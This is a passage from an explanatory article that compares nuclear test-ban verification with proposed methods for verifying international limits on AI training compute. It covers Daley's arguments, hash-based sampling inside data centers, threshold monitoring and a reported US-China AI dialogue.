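The history of the IMS gives little support to this premise. Seismologists have become much better at finding small events in the network's recordings, and the additional events they find are mostly earthquakes and mine blasts. Data on computing could well be different, because much of what happens in an AI data center is secret. But Daley gives no example of an agreement that failed because monitoring had become too good, so the worry is plausible but not an established pattern.

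His third premise is that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political decision, not a technical one. Opponents of a test ban could always assume that muffling an explosion was easy, and supporters that it was very hard, although muffling was a real method of cheating and both claims were partly technical. An opponent of an AI agreement could likewise describe one conceivable way to hide a training run and declare the agreement unverifiable. The dispute of 1963 and the long delay after it make this the best supported of the three premises.

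Daley argues that the three problems feed each other. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about cheating, and domestic critics use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. The IMS has mostly avoided this cycle because a government gives up little by sharing earthquake data. The cycle would threaten telemetry and workload records much more than it would threaten satellite searches, which need no access.

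### Revealing less and testing more

Daley's first remedy is what he calls "filterability". Before an agreement takes effect, technical experts would establish exactly what each monitoring method reveals beyond whether the rules were followed. They would test what leaks after many repeated questions, or when someone combines the answers with other data. The inspected country would also get a verifiable record of what monitors had collected and kept.

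*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that asks readers to find its flaws, shows what this might look like inside a declared data center:

1. Simple devices on the network cables record what goes in and out of the servers.
2. The devices send the other country only hashes of the data, like those in the IMS's digital signatures. The owner keeps the data itself.
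3. The other country picks some of the hashes at random and asks for a check.
4. The owner puts the matching data into an isolated computer system in the same facility. That system reports only what both sides agreed in advance, such as whether the work was permitted.

If monitors check one in every 1,000 pieces of work, someone who runs 3,000 prohibited pieces has a 95% chance of having at least one checked, while someone who runs only one has a 0.1% chance. The method is therefore much better suited to catching a long training run than a brief misuse of a finished model. It needs guards and inspectors to make sure nobody bypasses the devices, and it can't find an undeclared data center.

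False alarms would be a problem here as well. The draft notes that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The agreement will soon collapse if governments treat every fault as cheating, but dismissing every mismatch as a fault would give cheats an easy excuse. The draft recommends that the two sides find the common faults in testing and agree beforehand on how to investigate the rest.

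Daley's second remedy is to test claims about evasion in a similar spirit. Experts would agree on the assumptions, disclose who pays them, repeat each other's work and publish a range of uncertainty. A trusted panel could handle results that might help a cheat. NORSAR's seismologists already do something comparable, called threshold monitoring. They calculate the largest explosion that could have gone unnoticed at a particular site and time, rather than the smallest one the network could detect. An AI counterpart would estimate the largest secret training run that could have escaped notice in the past month. Politicians could still disagree about whether that size was acceptable, but they would be working from the same estimate.

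Finally, Daley wants rival countries to start joint technical tests before their negotiating positions harden, with the Group of Scientific Experts as an imperfect model. The group took 20 years, and AI would go through 10 to 40 cycles in that time at the pace of change that Andersson Sundén and colleagues assume. Daley therefore recommends short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with national or unofficial exercises. He expects his remedies to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

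### From dialogue to monitoring

The monitoring proposals discussed here come from researchers, not governments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside whether the United States and China could agree on a treaty. Daley assumes there is a deal both would accept. He thinks this is most plausible if neither expects a small lead in AI to last, because then each has more to gain from warning than from surprise. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to accept monitoring.

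On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. The next exchange is due by November. Such a channel could let one government ask the other about something suspicious, as the test-ban treaty would let its members do, but it wouldn't by itself provide data for checking the answer.

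Joint technical tests could be a modest next step because the two countries wouldn't have to agree on any limit first. The Group of Scientific Experts got its mandate 18 years before negotiations on the test-ban treaty began.
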